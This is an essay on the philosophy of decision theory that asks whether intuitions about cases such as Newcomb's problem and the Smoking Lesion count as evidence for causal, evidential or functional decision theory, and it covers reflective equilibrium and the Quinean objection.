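# Are intuitions evidence for theories of rational agency?

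## Theories of rational choice and the intuitions used to test them

A normative theory of rational agency is a theory of what an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. It does not cover whether a person should care about money, her children or her reputation, which is a question for ethics or for the person herself. Philosophers call this kind of rationality instrumental, and decision theory is the field that studies it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, notes that decision theory applies to moral choices as much as to self-interested ones, because it includes no standard for judging ultimate aims.

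Decision theorists often test their theories against intuitions, which are judgements or impressions formed without conscious inference. If a theory implies that an agent in an imagined case should do something that seems plainly foolish, many decision theorists count that against the theory. Critics who follow the empiricist philosopher W. V. Quine reply that only experience and observation are evidence, and that an impression of foolishness is just a fact about the person who has it.

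The dispute would not arise for a descriptive theory, which concerns what people do choose, because behaviour tests it directly. Classical economists often used expected utility (defined below) descriptively, and it predicted many real decisions wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that this failure does not settle whether people ought to choose by expected utility, since they may be making mistakes. Evidence against a normative theory therefore has to come from elsewhere, and intuitions are the usual candidate.

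### Expected utility

Suppose a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Walking dry but with an umbrella to carry is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. These numbers are utilities, and most theorists now read them as measures of how strongly she prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

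EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it only 4, so she should leave it.

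One argument for maximising expected utility is that the policy does better in the long run. Another relies on representation theorems. According to these theorems, if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, there exist a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities match those preferences. One common condition is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. It is a further claim, not proved by the theorems, that rational preferences must meet the conditions, and it appeals partly because the conditions seem right.

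### Three theories of choice

The formula does not specify what "if the agent does A" means. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, there is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first result does not cause the second. Similarly, an act can be evidence for a state of the world without causing it, and decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence should count when evaluating the act.

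According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, indicates the best outcome. P_A(o) is then the ordinary conditional probability of o given A. In effect, the agent considers how glad she would be to learn that she had performed each available act.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. The probability of anything the act cannot influence stays the same whichever act the agent considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes efficacy, which is producing a good outcome, from auspiciousness, which is producing a sign of one.

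Functional decision theory (FDT) is much younger. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function from beliefs and aims to a choice. On their theory, an agent should choose as if fixing the function's output wherever it runs or somebody predicts it. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but nobody can coherently imagine them giving different answers to 6288 + 1048.

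The three theories reason differently about a case with twins. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects, because her choice cannot affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. A follower of EDT cooperates, because her cooperating is good evidence that her twin does the same. A follower of FDT also cooperates, but she reasons that the same procedure produces both choices and that she is settling its output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that perhaps the largest open problem for their theory is how to work out, in general, what else would differ if a fixed function had a different output.

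In everyday decisions, where an act is correlated with good or bad states of the world only because it causes them, all three theories give the same answer. Horwich (1985) therefore argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitive evidence from familiar decisions cannot settle the issue between CDT and EDT. The representation theorems do not settle it either, because the philosopher James Joyce proved one that yields CDT or EDT depending on how one interprets the probabilities. This is why much of the argument depends on unfamiliar cases.

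### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these cases, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this and can either one-box (take only the closed box) or two-box (take both).

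| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Assume that utility goes up in step with dollars. EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT one-boxes, and by a wide margin. The predictor could be much less accurate without changing this. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates the expected values for any accuracy R. One-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. The two are equal at R = 0.5005, so EDT favors one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. People's intuitions may not favor one-boxing at accuracies that low. Nozick presumed that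 everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 60%, but Neal thinks he was wrong and that many people would still take only one.

The argument for two-boxing does not depend on how accurate the predictor is. The money is either in the closed box or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Call the probability that it is there p. On CDT, one-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. Decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world. FDT recommends one-boxing, as EDT does. It also gives the same values, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, because a follower of FDT who imagines her procedure giving a different answer also imagines the prediction changing to match.

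Dominance is a persuasive principle, but it needs a restriction. Consider a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass his exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as independent of whether he studies. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, show that whether two-boxing dominates in Newcomb's problem depends on how one describes the states. Suppose the columns of the table are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning requires states that are independent of the acts, but the table alone doesn't settle which kind of independence is needed. Causal decision theorists require causal independence,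 which the contents of the box have. Evidential decision theorists require that the act be no evidence about the state, as Greene explains, and so they reject the dominance argument for two-boxing.

The evidential calculation requires the predictor's 99% accuracy to hold for this agent, given everything she knows about herself, and not just for people in general. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story in which a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and that nearly all philosophy students two-box. She can work out before choosing that the closed box is empty, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Neal then designs versions of the problem that someone could run in practice, in which the predictor is only modestly accurate and the agent can't work out the prediction in this way. He argues that common-sense intuitions clearly apply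 once the case is concrete, and that they favour two-boxing.

People's common-sense judgments may not agree. *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (Slate, 2002) quotes Nozick's report that almost everyone he asked found the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that they divided almost evenly over what it was.

### The Smoking Lesion

People who find one-boxing clearly right use Newcomb's problem as a counterexample to CDT. The standard counterexample to EDT is the Smoking Lesion, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion and can do nothing about it. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding the cancer is worth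 $1,000,000.

Most people judge that she should smoke if she enjoys it. CDT agrees, because her risk of cancer is the same whatever she does and smoking is worth an extra $1,000. But smoking is evidence of the lesion, and EDT takes that evidence into account when evaluating the act. Take an extreme version, in which everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody without it does. Refraining then has an evidential expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while smoking has 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, but here EDT recommends giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about something already fixed. EDT opposes smoking even when the correlation is far weaker, as long as smoking raises the probability of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

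Nozick described a case with the same structure. Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inheritable disease that is correlated with a taste for academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but considers becoming an athlete because athletes are less likely to be that man's sons. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis.

Some evidential theorists answer with the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed. The agent can notice her own craving, and once she takes it into account, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion. This version of EDT permits her to smoke, but it also recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who favoured EDT because it recommends one-boxing loses that reason for favouring it.

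Causal decision theorists argue that refraining from smoking is clearly irrational and that one-boxing is the same mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the cases are alike, because the predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. They point out that even a follower of CDT would treat the two differently if she could bind herself early enough. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor made her prediction, since that would cause the million to be there, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke. An agent who follows FDT both one-boxes and smokes. Whether that combination counts in favour of FDT depends on how much weight the two verdicts deserve.

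Other philosophers also treat verdicts as results that a theory has to match. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Newcomb cases support CDT, that examples from Arif Ahmed support EDT, and that a new account is needed "to get all cases right".

### What an intuition is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) groups the main accounts of intuition into three families. On the simplest, intuitions are beliefs. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, wrote that our intuitions "are simply opinions". But people can have an intuition and disbelieve it. Someone who has solved a paradox often still finds the rejected premise compelling, much as two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to a person who has measured them. Restricting the account to beliefs that arise without conscious inference does not solve this problem, and the restricted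 account still counts ordinary perceptual beliefs and memories as intuitions.

Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions may be inclinations to believe, which can draw a person towards a claim without making her accept it. That fits the convinced two-boxer who still feels drawn to leaving the $1,000 behind. Critics object that an intuition is an event, while an inclination can last for years. A person driving in heavy traffic may be inclined to accept a principle of set theory, should it come up, without having an intuition about it at the time.

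George Bealer and others hold that an intuition is a distinct kind of conscious state, called an intellectual seeming. For example, a law of logic may not seem either true or false at first, but after a moment's thought it just seems true. Timothy Williamson has replied that he is aware of no intellectual seeming in himself beyond a conscious inclination to believe.

Most of the debate in decision theory can proceed without settling what intuitions are, but the answer affects how convincing an appeal to intuition seems. If Lewis is right that intuitions are opinions, then someone who calls two-boxing counterintuitive is saying that they think it wrong, and an opponent may fairly ask why. If intuitions are seemings, they look more like perceptions, and reasoning can arguably start from them.

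The more important distinction for what follows is between verdict intuitions and principle intuitions. A verdict intuition is about what someone should choose in a particular case, such as the intuition that the agent with the possible lesion may as well smoke. A principle intuition is that a general rule of choice is correct, such as the rule that one should never take an option that does worse in every state. Newcomb's problem provokes both kinds. The Stanford dissertation *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984) presents it as a conflict between two intuitively attractive principles, dominance and the maximising of conditional expected utility. It sides with dominance and concludes that the problem is a counterexample to the evidential theory. The verdict in that argument comes from a principle, so treating the two as separate support would be double counting. The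 method of reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and verdicts to each other until they fit, uses both kinds of intuition.

Intuitive verdicts can also depend on how a case is described. In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist offers someone a $1,000 bill on her way to the bank. The previous Friday, he put $1 million in her account if he predicted that she would refuse the bill. Greene considers this equivalent to the version with boxes, but finds that it shows much more clearly how little refusing the bill can achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two other cases. In one, a driver rescues a hitchhiker dying in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe. In the other, Newcomb's boxes are both transparent, and the agent can see the million before she chooses. They argue that the two cases have the same structure, yet some philosophers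 judge that one should pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the imagery, or the moral overtones of betraying a rescuer, explains the difference, and say it is hard to trust intuitions this sensitive to framing very much. They have an interest in discounting these intuitions, because FDT requires leaving the visible $1,000 behind, which is irrational on the most common view.

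### Using, causing and justifying

"Intuitions support the theory" can mean several things. One is that theorists use intuitions when they argue. This claim about what philosophers do is less certain than it seems. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have examined influential philosophical texts and argue that the support for their conclusions comes from arguments rather than intuitions. Defenders of the usual view reply that an author can argue for a verdict and still treat the intuition as support for it.

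The claim that intuitions support a theory can also mean that they cause people to believe it, which is a matter for psychology. A student may accept causal decision theory because two-boxing in Newcomb's problem seemed obvious to her, or because her teacher was a two-boxer. Neither explanation of her belief shows whether the theory is true.

The claim that intuitions are evidence can also mean that they justify belief in a theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, having an intuition that something is so gives a person prima facie justification for believing it, that is, justification that holds unless something outweighs or undermines it. "Evidence" can then refer either to having the intuition or to the proposition that seems true. When a philosopher argues from the Smoking Lesion, her premise is normally that the agent should smoke, not that this seems true to her.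 But if someone asks what entitles her to the premise, she may have nothing to point to except that it seems true. A Quinean critic can grant that theorists use intuitions and that intuitions produce belief, but deny the claim at issue, which is that intuitions justify that belief.

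## The case for counting intuitions as evidence

### Reflective equilibrium

Defenders of intuitions usually rely on a method called reflective equilibrium, which began as an account of how to justify rules of logic. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a rule of inference is justified by fitting the particular inferences that people make and accept, and that an inference is justified by fitting the rules. People change a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought the circle was a good one, because agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification that either needs.

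Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, describe how Goodman extended this account to inductive reasoning. David Hume had asked what justifies people in expecting food to nourish them tomorrow because it nourished them in the past. On Goodman's view, the expectation is justified because it follows from rules that fit the inductive practice people accept on reflection.

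The political philosopher John Rawls applied the method to justice and introduced its name in 1971. Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, divides it into three stages. A person first collects her judgements about the subject, most of them about particular cases. She then looks for principles that would have led her to the same judgements if she had applied them. The judgements and principles will conflict somewhere, so she goes back and forth, revising whichever is less secure, until they fit. Defenders usually treat a perfect fit as an ideal that people may never reach. Rawls restricted the first stage to "considered judgements", which a person holds confidently and steadily, and did not make while she was upset, frightened or had something to gain from the answer.

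Suppose, for example, that someone wants a rule for choosing between options and starts with three judgements. She thinks it sensible to accept a coin toss that wins her $30 on heads and loses her $10 on tails. She thinks that a traveller whose last $100 is just enough for the night bus home should not stake it on a coin toss that returns $250 or nothing. And she thinks that a man who paid $60 for a concert ticket, but now feels ill and would rather stay in, should go anyway so that he doesn't waste the money.

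Her first draft of a principle is to choose the option with the highest expected sum of money. This fits the first judgement, because the toss is worth 0.5 × $30 − 0.5 × $10 = $10. It conflicts with the second, because the traveller's gamble is worth 0.5 × $250 = $125, which is more than the $100 she has for her bus fare. Here the judgement is more secure than the principle, which ignores the fact that getting home matters more to the traveller than anything she could do with another $150. So the person replaces money with utility. If having nothing is worth 0 to the traveller, having $100 is worth 10 and having $250 is worth 12, then keeping the money has an expected utility of 10 and gambling has an expected utility of 6.

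The new principle fits the first two judgements but not the third. The $60 is gone whether the man goes out or stays in, so it can't make going out the better option. This time she gives up the judgement, because it stops seeming right once she notices that he cannot get the money back.

It is often less clear whether the judgement or the principle should give way. Cath notes that defenders of the method say less about this than one might like, beyond the idea that the strength of the judgement and the power of the principle both matter. Stich and Nisbett think that Goodman would have accepted any of a wide range of resolutions. In Newcomb's problem, someone may feel equally sure that the agent should take only one box and that the dominance principle is correct. One person may drop the verdict and accept causal decision theory, while another may keep the verdict and restrict the dominance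 principle. Both can end up with beliefs that fit together, and the method as described so far gives neither a reason to change their view.

Partly for this reason, most defenders prefer a wide version of the method, in which judgements and principles must also fit the person's other relevant beliefs. Rawls had in mind beliefs about rival theories and the arguments for them. A decision theorist might add beliefs about causation, or about how one person can predict another. The wide version gives the two people more to argue about, but it does not guarantee that they will agree.

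### Justifying a principle or only finding it

Philosophers who follow these steps can still disagree about what the steps achieve. On one reading, the judgements help to justify the principles. Many defenders hold that beliefs gain support by fitting together. Critics object that coherence can only increase support that some of the beliefs already have, since even a fictional story can be coherent. Cath reports that several commentators therefore interpret the method as assuming that an initial judgement has some justification of its own, as long as nothing counts against it. This amounts to treating intuitions as prima facie evidence. A principle has to fit the content of the judgement, because a normative theory cannot conflict with the mere fact that people make that judgement.

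On the other reading, judgements only help people find principles worth considering, and support for them has to come from elsewhere. According to an anecdote, the chemist August Kekulé discovered the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail, but no chemist would cite the dream as evidence. Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, uses this story to distinguish discovering a philosophical claim from justifying it. He also quotes the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that common moral opinions "do not supply an argument, but they make us look for one".

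The traveller's case fits both readings. The judgement about her could itself be evidence against maximising money, or it could draw attention to the evidence, which is the fact that her first $100 matters more to her than the next $150. The second reading is attractive because this fact is easy to state. That reading is harder to apply to a principle such as dominance, for which people often can give no further reason.

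### Cohen's argument that people are fundamentally rational

If intuitions justify norms of reasoning, it is hard to see how psychologists could show that most people reason badly. Many psychologists thought they had shown this by the end of the 1970s. In one of their tests, people see one side of several cards and must say which ones they need to check to find out whether a rule holds, such as the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that only 5 of 128 university students in one group got such a problem right.

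In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment of this kind could show that ordinary people are irrational in their underlying abilities. As Stich explains, Cohen thought that norms of reasoning rest on intuitions, which he defined as "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge that something is so. A theorist looks for the simplest set of principles that captures most of these intuitions. She can tolerate some exceptions, just as physicists tolerate small departures from the ideal gas laws.

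Cohen called people's underlying ability to tell good inferences from bad ones their competence. A psychologist who wants to describe this competence has to use the same intuitions as the theorist, and she simplifies them in the same way, so she will arrive at the same principles. If she found that people's competence was different from what everyone had supposed, her finding would be new data about their intuitions, and the theorist would have to change the norms to match. Stanovich (1999) identifies two premises that together guarantee human rationality on this view: that the norms come from reflective equilibrium with people's intuitions as the input, and that those intuitions come from people's reasoning competence.

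Cohen accepted that people make mistakes, which he called errors of performance and compared to grammatical slips. English speakers often produce ungrammatical sentences because they are tired or lose track of what they were saying, but this does not show that they have the wrong grammar for their own language. Some of the experimental results are easier to explain if Cohen was right. In one experiment, 22 of 24 people solved the card test when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a certain stamp, so people can evidently handle some rules of this form in a familiar setting.

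Cohen gave intuitions far more authority than prima facie evidence has. If people's underlying intuitions conflicted with an axiom of rational choice, he would have to conclude that the axiom was wrong.

Stich replies that the comparison with grammar works against Cohen. Linguistic competence varies between groups of speakers, and he sees no reason to assume that competence in reasoning does not. If it does vary, Cohen's method produces several sets of norms and no way to choose among them. One could say that each person's competence is right for that person, but then any inference, however bad, could count as rational for somebody. One could also side with the majority, but there may not be one, and Stich thinks the majority is sometimes plainly wrong. Whether competence varies this much is an empirical question. Stich considered such variation very plausible, but the experiments he cites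 mostly record people's answers, and the same competence may produce different answers under different conditions.

### The gambler's fallacy

The philosopher Stich and the psychologist Nisbett had raised a related problem for Goodman the year before Cohen's paper appeared. They argued that people can settle on a bad rule and find that it fits their practice very well.

Their best-known example is the gambler's fallacy. A man at a roulette table keeps losing on his favourite number and becomes more confident with every spin that it is about to come up. He is following the rule that, in a fair game, an outcome gets more likely the longer it has failed to occur. The rule is false, because the number has the same chance on every spin of a fair wheel. But he bets by it and would probably endorse it if asked. The rule may come from stretching a sensible habit too far. Someone waiting for a working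 lift is right to think that the longer she has waited, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds.

Casual gamblers have accepted the rule, and so did Henry Coppée, who was professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when his logic textbook first came out. In the revised edition of 1874, he wrote that if some face of a die has failed to appear in very many throws, its chances become "stronger and stronger".

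Stich and Nisbett add two examples from experiments. In one, people learn how many patients recovered with and without a treatment:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

Of the 664 treated patients, 581 recovered, as did 287 of the 328 untreated ones, which is 87.5% in both groups. Yet many people conclude that the treatment works, and some explain that most of the treated patients got better. In the other example, the children of very tall parents are usually closer to average height than their parents are, because the heights of parents and children are imperfectly correlated. Most people instead expect the children to be, on average, as far above the norm as their parents.

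If Goodman was right, the people who accept these rules are justified in accepting them, which Stich and Nisbett think is absurd. The experiments show that people make these inferences, but Stich and Nisbett concede that there is less evidence that people would keep the rules after thinking carefully about them. Coppée is their most convincing case because he had thought about the rule enough to teach it.

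The argument also depends on an intuition. A follower of Goodman could insist that the rule is justified for the gambler, who has no higher authority to consult than his own reflection. Stich and Nisbett answer that this is bizarre, and that almost every philosopher they know of would agree. They are using a verdict about a case to test an account of justification, so their argument challenges the claim that fitting a person's own judgements is enough to justify a rule, but it does not show that intuitions have no evidential value. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich later argued against the whole tradition he calls analytic epistemology, not just reflective equilibrium.

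### Judgements that survive scrutiny

Defenders can answer that only judgements that survive scrutiny should count. The conjunction fallacy is an example of a judgement that does not. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people short descriptions of a man and asked how likely he was to belong to various groups. When he sounded like a Republican but not like a lawyer, people rated him more likely to be a Republican lawyer than to be a lawyer. This cannot be right, because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer.

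Some critics use this result against reflective equilibrium. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, argues that it is an example of the method at work. The method's inputs are considered judgements, not untutored gut reactions, and the mistaken judgement disappears after a short lesson in probability. In that lesson, people correct one intuition by relying on a more robust one, which is that a group can't be smaller than a part of itself. This seems obviously true. Lenman treats the effects of wording similarly. A person who supports a policy after one set of leading questions and opposes it after another has discovered that he did not have a stable view.

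Stich and Nisbett object that people can learn bad rules as well as good ones. They led a few people who had rejected the gambler's fallacy to doubt themselves by pointing out that a fair coin should produce about as many heads as tails in the long run, and suggesting that extra tails must therefore follow a long streak of heads. They stopped for moral reasons before anybody was converted, but they expect that a professor could often complete the conversion. They conclude that reflection need not lead a person to any particular result, because much depends on who guides it.

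This is less damaging than it looks, because further scrutiny can reveal the mistake in the bad argument. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then splits evenly over the next 1,000 tosses. It has now landed heads 510 times out of 1,010, or about 50.5%, so the proportion has moved close to a half without any extra tails to offset the first ten heads. Someone who understands this has a reason to reject the professor's argument, and it is a better reason than the professor's authority.

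But this reply relies on a distinction between good and bad scrutiny. That distinction is fairly easy to draw in probability, because there are proofs, and anyone who doubts them can toss coins and count. Decision theorists have no equally accepted way to check a verdict about Newcomb's problem. Philosophers have examined the problem since 1969, and well-informed people still defend both answers. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* proposes adding a check for biased intuitions to reflective equilibrium. Such a check could remove a judgement that depends on irrelevant wording, but it would not settle a disagreement between two people whose judgements both pass.

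### Deferring to experts

The other answer is to use the judgements of experts. Stich and Nisbett point out that a gambler would do better to consult a statistician than to rely on his own judgement. People defer to experts about medicine and mathematics, and they are usually right to do so. A rule of inference is then justified when it fits the considered practice of the relevant experts, whatever the person using it thinks. This gives the right result for all three of Stich and Nisbett's examples.

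They nevertheless reject the proposal as a definition of justification. Someone who says that a rule is justified although all the recognised authorities reject it may be foolish, but she is not contradicting herself, as she would be if "justified" meant "accepted by the authorities". Coppée's textbook illustrates the problem, since a student would have treated him as an authority on reasoning even though he was wrong.

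Stich and Nisbett suggest instead that to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. They accept that some disputes over which people to trust will then have no rational resolution and will depend on things like social power. This would be an uncomfortable result for decision theory. Experts agree about how to calculate an expected utility, and a beginner should trust them about that. But they disagree about Newcomb's problem, so causal and evidential decision theorists could each choose the experts who share their view.

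### Whether philosophers use intuitions as evidence at all

Herok thinks the dispute starts from a mistaken description of what philosophers do. He accepts that they often use intuitive claims as premises, but he denies, at least for ethics, that they offer the fact that a claim seems true as a reason to accept it.

One of his examples is from Plato's *Republic*. A man borrows weapons from a friend, who then goes mad and asks for them back. It seems clear that the man should not return them, and this counts against the idea that justice means paying back what one has received. But Plato also gives a reason for this judgment, which is that friends owe each other some good and no harm.

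Herok also discusses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote about whether a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people so that it kills one. She first thought he may, but decades later she changed her mind. She said that another philosopher, Alexander Friedman, had persuaded her by pointing out that nobody had managed to explain why diverting the trolley would be permissible. She did not say that her intuition had changed.

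Herok thinks that philosophers who give no reason for a premise are usually relying on something their readers already accept, for whatever reason. Intuitions can also help persuade people. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that is empty and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but most people find this hard to believe. They find it much easier to believe that switching helps when there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight. A teacher who uses the larger version is relying on an intuition to persuade students, but the proof does not depend on it.

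Philosophers may treat intuitions as evidence without saying so. Herok replies that if they did, their opponents would try to show that this evidence is weak, and the opponents don't. He cites Torbjörn Tännsjö, a utilitarian who believes in a duty to create happy people. Tännsjö explains why this conclusion seems false to many people, but he does not argue that its seeming false is a poor reason to reject it. This example helps Herok less than he suggests, since Tännsjö would have little need to explain why the conclusion seems false if that counted for nothing.

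Herok believes that most of his argument applies to philosophy in general, but says the case outside ethics needs more work. Decision theory gives him mixed support. Causal decision theorists do give a reason for smoking in the Smoking Lesion, which is that smoking leaves the risk of cancer unchanged. But Neal's claim that common sense favours two-boxing in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem looks very much like an appeal to intuition as evidence. Even a correct account of philosophers' practice would not settle whether they are entitled to use intuitions as evidence.

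### Intuitions as inclinations to believe

Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, argue more directly that intuitions do not have the evidential role people give them. A causal process connects perception to the things people see, but nobody has found a comparable process that connects intuitions to facts about other possible worlds, abstract objects or what people ought to do. Since philosophers often investigate such facts, Earlenbaugh and Molyneux conclude that intuitions must have some other role.

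On one view, an intuition is a kind of inclination to believe. An argument succeeds among philosophers if it starts from premises that most of them are inclined to believe, whether or not those inclinations have any connection to the truth. Someone who says she believes a claim because it is intuitive is much like someone who says she ordered the soup because she felt like soup. She explains why she believes the claim but gives no one else a reason to believe it.

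Earlenbaugh and Molyneux consider the objection that an intuition, unlike an inclination, is a passing event. They reply that it can be true that a philosopher has a certain intuition even while he is asleep.

Earlenbaugh and Molyneux accept that some such inclinations may be reliable because of how they evolved, and they expect reliability to vary widely between subjects. Their case against intuitions about rationality is therefore only as strong as the claim that nothing connects those intuitions to the facts. Alvin Goldman and Joel Pust, whose work they build on, suggested that the connection is easy to explain if philosophers are studying their own concepts, since people who have a concept are generally good at applying it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reject this because many philosophers say they are studying something else. George Bealer offers a different defence of intuitions, which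 belongs with the reply to the Quinean objection.

Cohen's account would also connect intuitions to the norms of reasoning. If the norms are just the principles that best fit people's intuitions, it is easy to see why intuitions are evidence for them. But then Stich can ask whose intuitions fix the norms. That question does not arise if the norms are independent of what anyone thinks, but then it is harder to explain why an intuition should be a guide to them. Defenders of intuitions have to either answer Stich or give that explanation, and the examples of bad reasoning make it difficult to answer him by simply trusting everyone's intuitions.

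### Consequences for decision theory

If Earlenbaugh and Molyneux are right, the Smoking Lesion shows that it will be hard to persuade people of evidential decision theory, but not that the theory is likely to be false. The same applies to one-boxing intuitions and causal decision theory. Both verdicts about cases and general principles would lose support. Much of the appeal of transitivity and dominance is that they seem right, and if that were not evidence for them, the representation theorems would support expected utility much less. Theorists could still look for inconsistencies and compare how well agents do under each theory, but they would need a reason to treat doing well as the standard, other than that it seems obvious.

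Herok's view has milder consequences, but it limits how much a single case can prove. The verdict on the Smoking Lesion would be only as good as the reason for it, which is that smoking does not cause the cancer. An evidential decision theorist already knows this and denies that it settles what the agent should do. The case would still help explain the disagreement, and it did lead to the tickle defence, but it would give causal decision theory no support beyond what the causal principle already gives it.

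If considered judgements are prima facie evidence, conflicting with them counts against a theory of choice, but some judgements carry much more weight than others. Almost everyone agrees that the student who decides not to study for his exam is making a mistake, and all three theories can explain why. If a theory implied that his reasoning was sound, that would be strong evidence against it. Verdicts about Newcomb's problem are much weaker evidence, because people who know the arguments and have thought about them for years still disagree.

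## The Quinean objection and the replies to it

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) regarded philosophy as part of natural science, with no evidence of its own. He wrote mainly about logic, language and scientific knowledge, and others constructed the objection to intuitions about rational choice from his views on evidence. The most useful statement of those views comes from an opponent, George Bealer. In his half of *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992), a symposium with P. F. Strawson, Bealer reduces Quine's position to three principles and argues that nobody can coherently accept them.

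### Three principles

Bealer calls the principles empiricism, holism and naturalism:

- Empiricism: a person's prima facie evidence consists of her experiences and observations.
- Holism: what makes a theory justified for a person is that it is the simplest overall explanation of most or all of her prima facie evidence, or a part of that explanation.
- Naturalism: the natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need, provide that explanation.

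Together these principles imply that a theory is justified only if it belongs to natural science. A theory of what people ought to choose doesn't seem to belong, because a scientist can explain everything people do and say about their choices without asserting that any choice is the rational one. An intuition that a choice is rational cannot support the theory, since on the first principle only experiences and observations are evidence. The fact that somebody has the intuition is observable, but it is for psychologists to explain.

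According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web, in which an observation can confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis only in connection with a larger theory. This view is called holism. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but in that case scientists eventually replaced Newton's theory. The observations alone did not determine which belief to change. Quine concluded that people could in principle revise any belief, even a law of logic, if doing so made the whole theory simpler.

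On the Quinean view, mathematics is justified because scientists need it. A Quinean can therefore keep the probability calculus and the representation theorems, since both are mathematics. But she has to give up the further claim that people's preferences ought to meet the conditions in those theorems.

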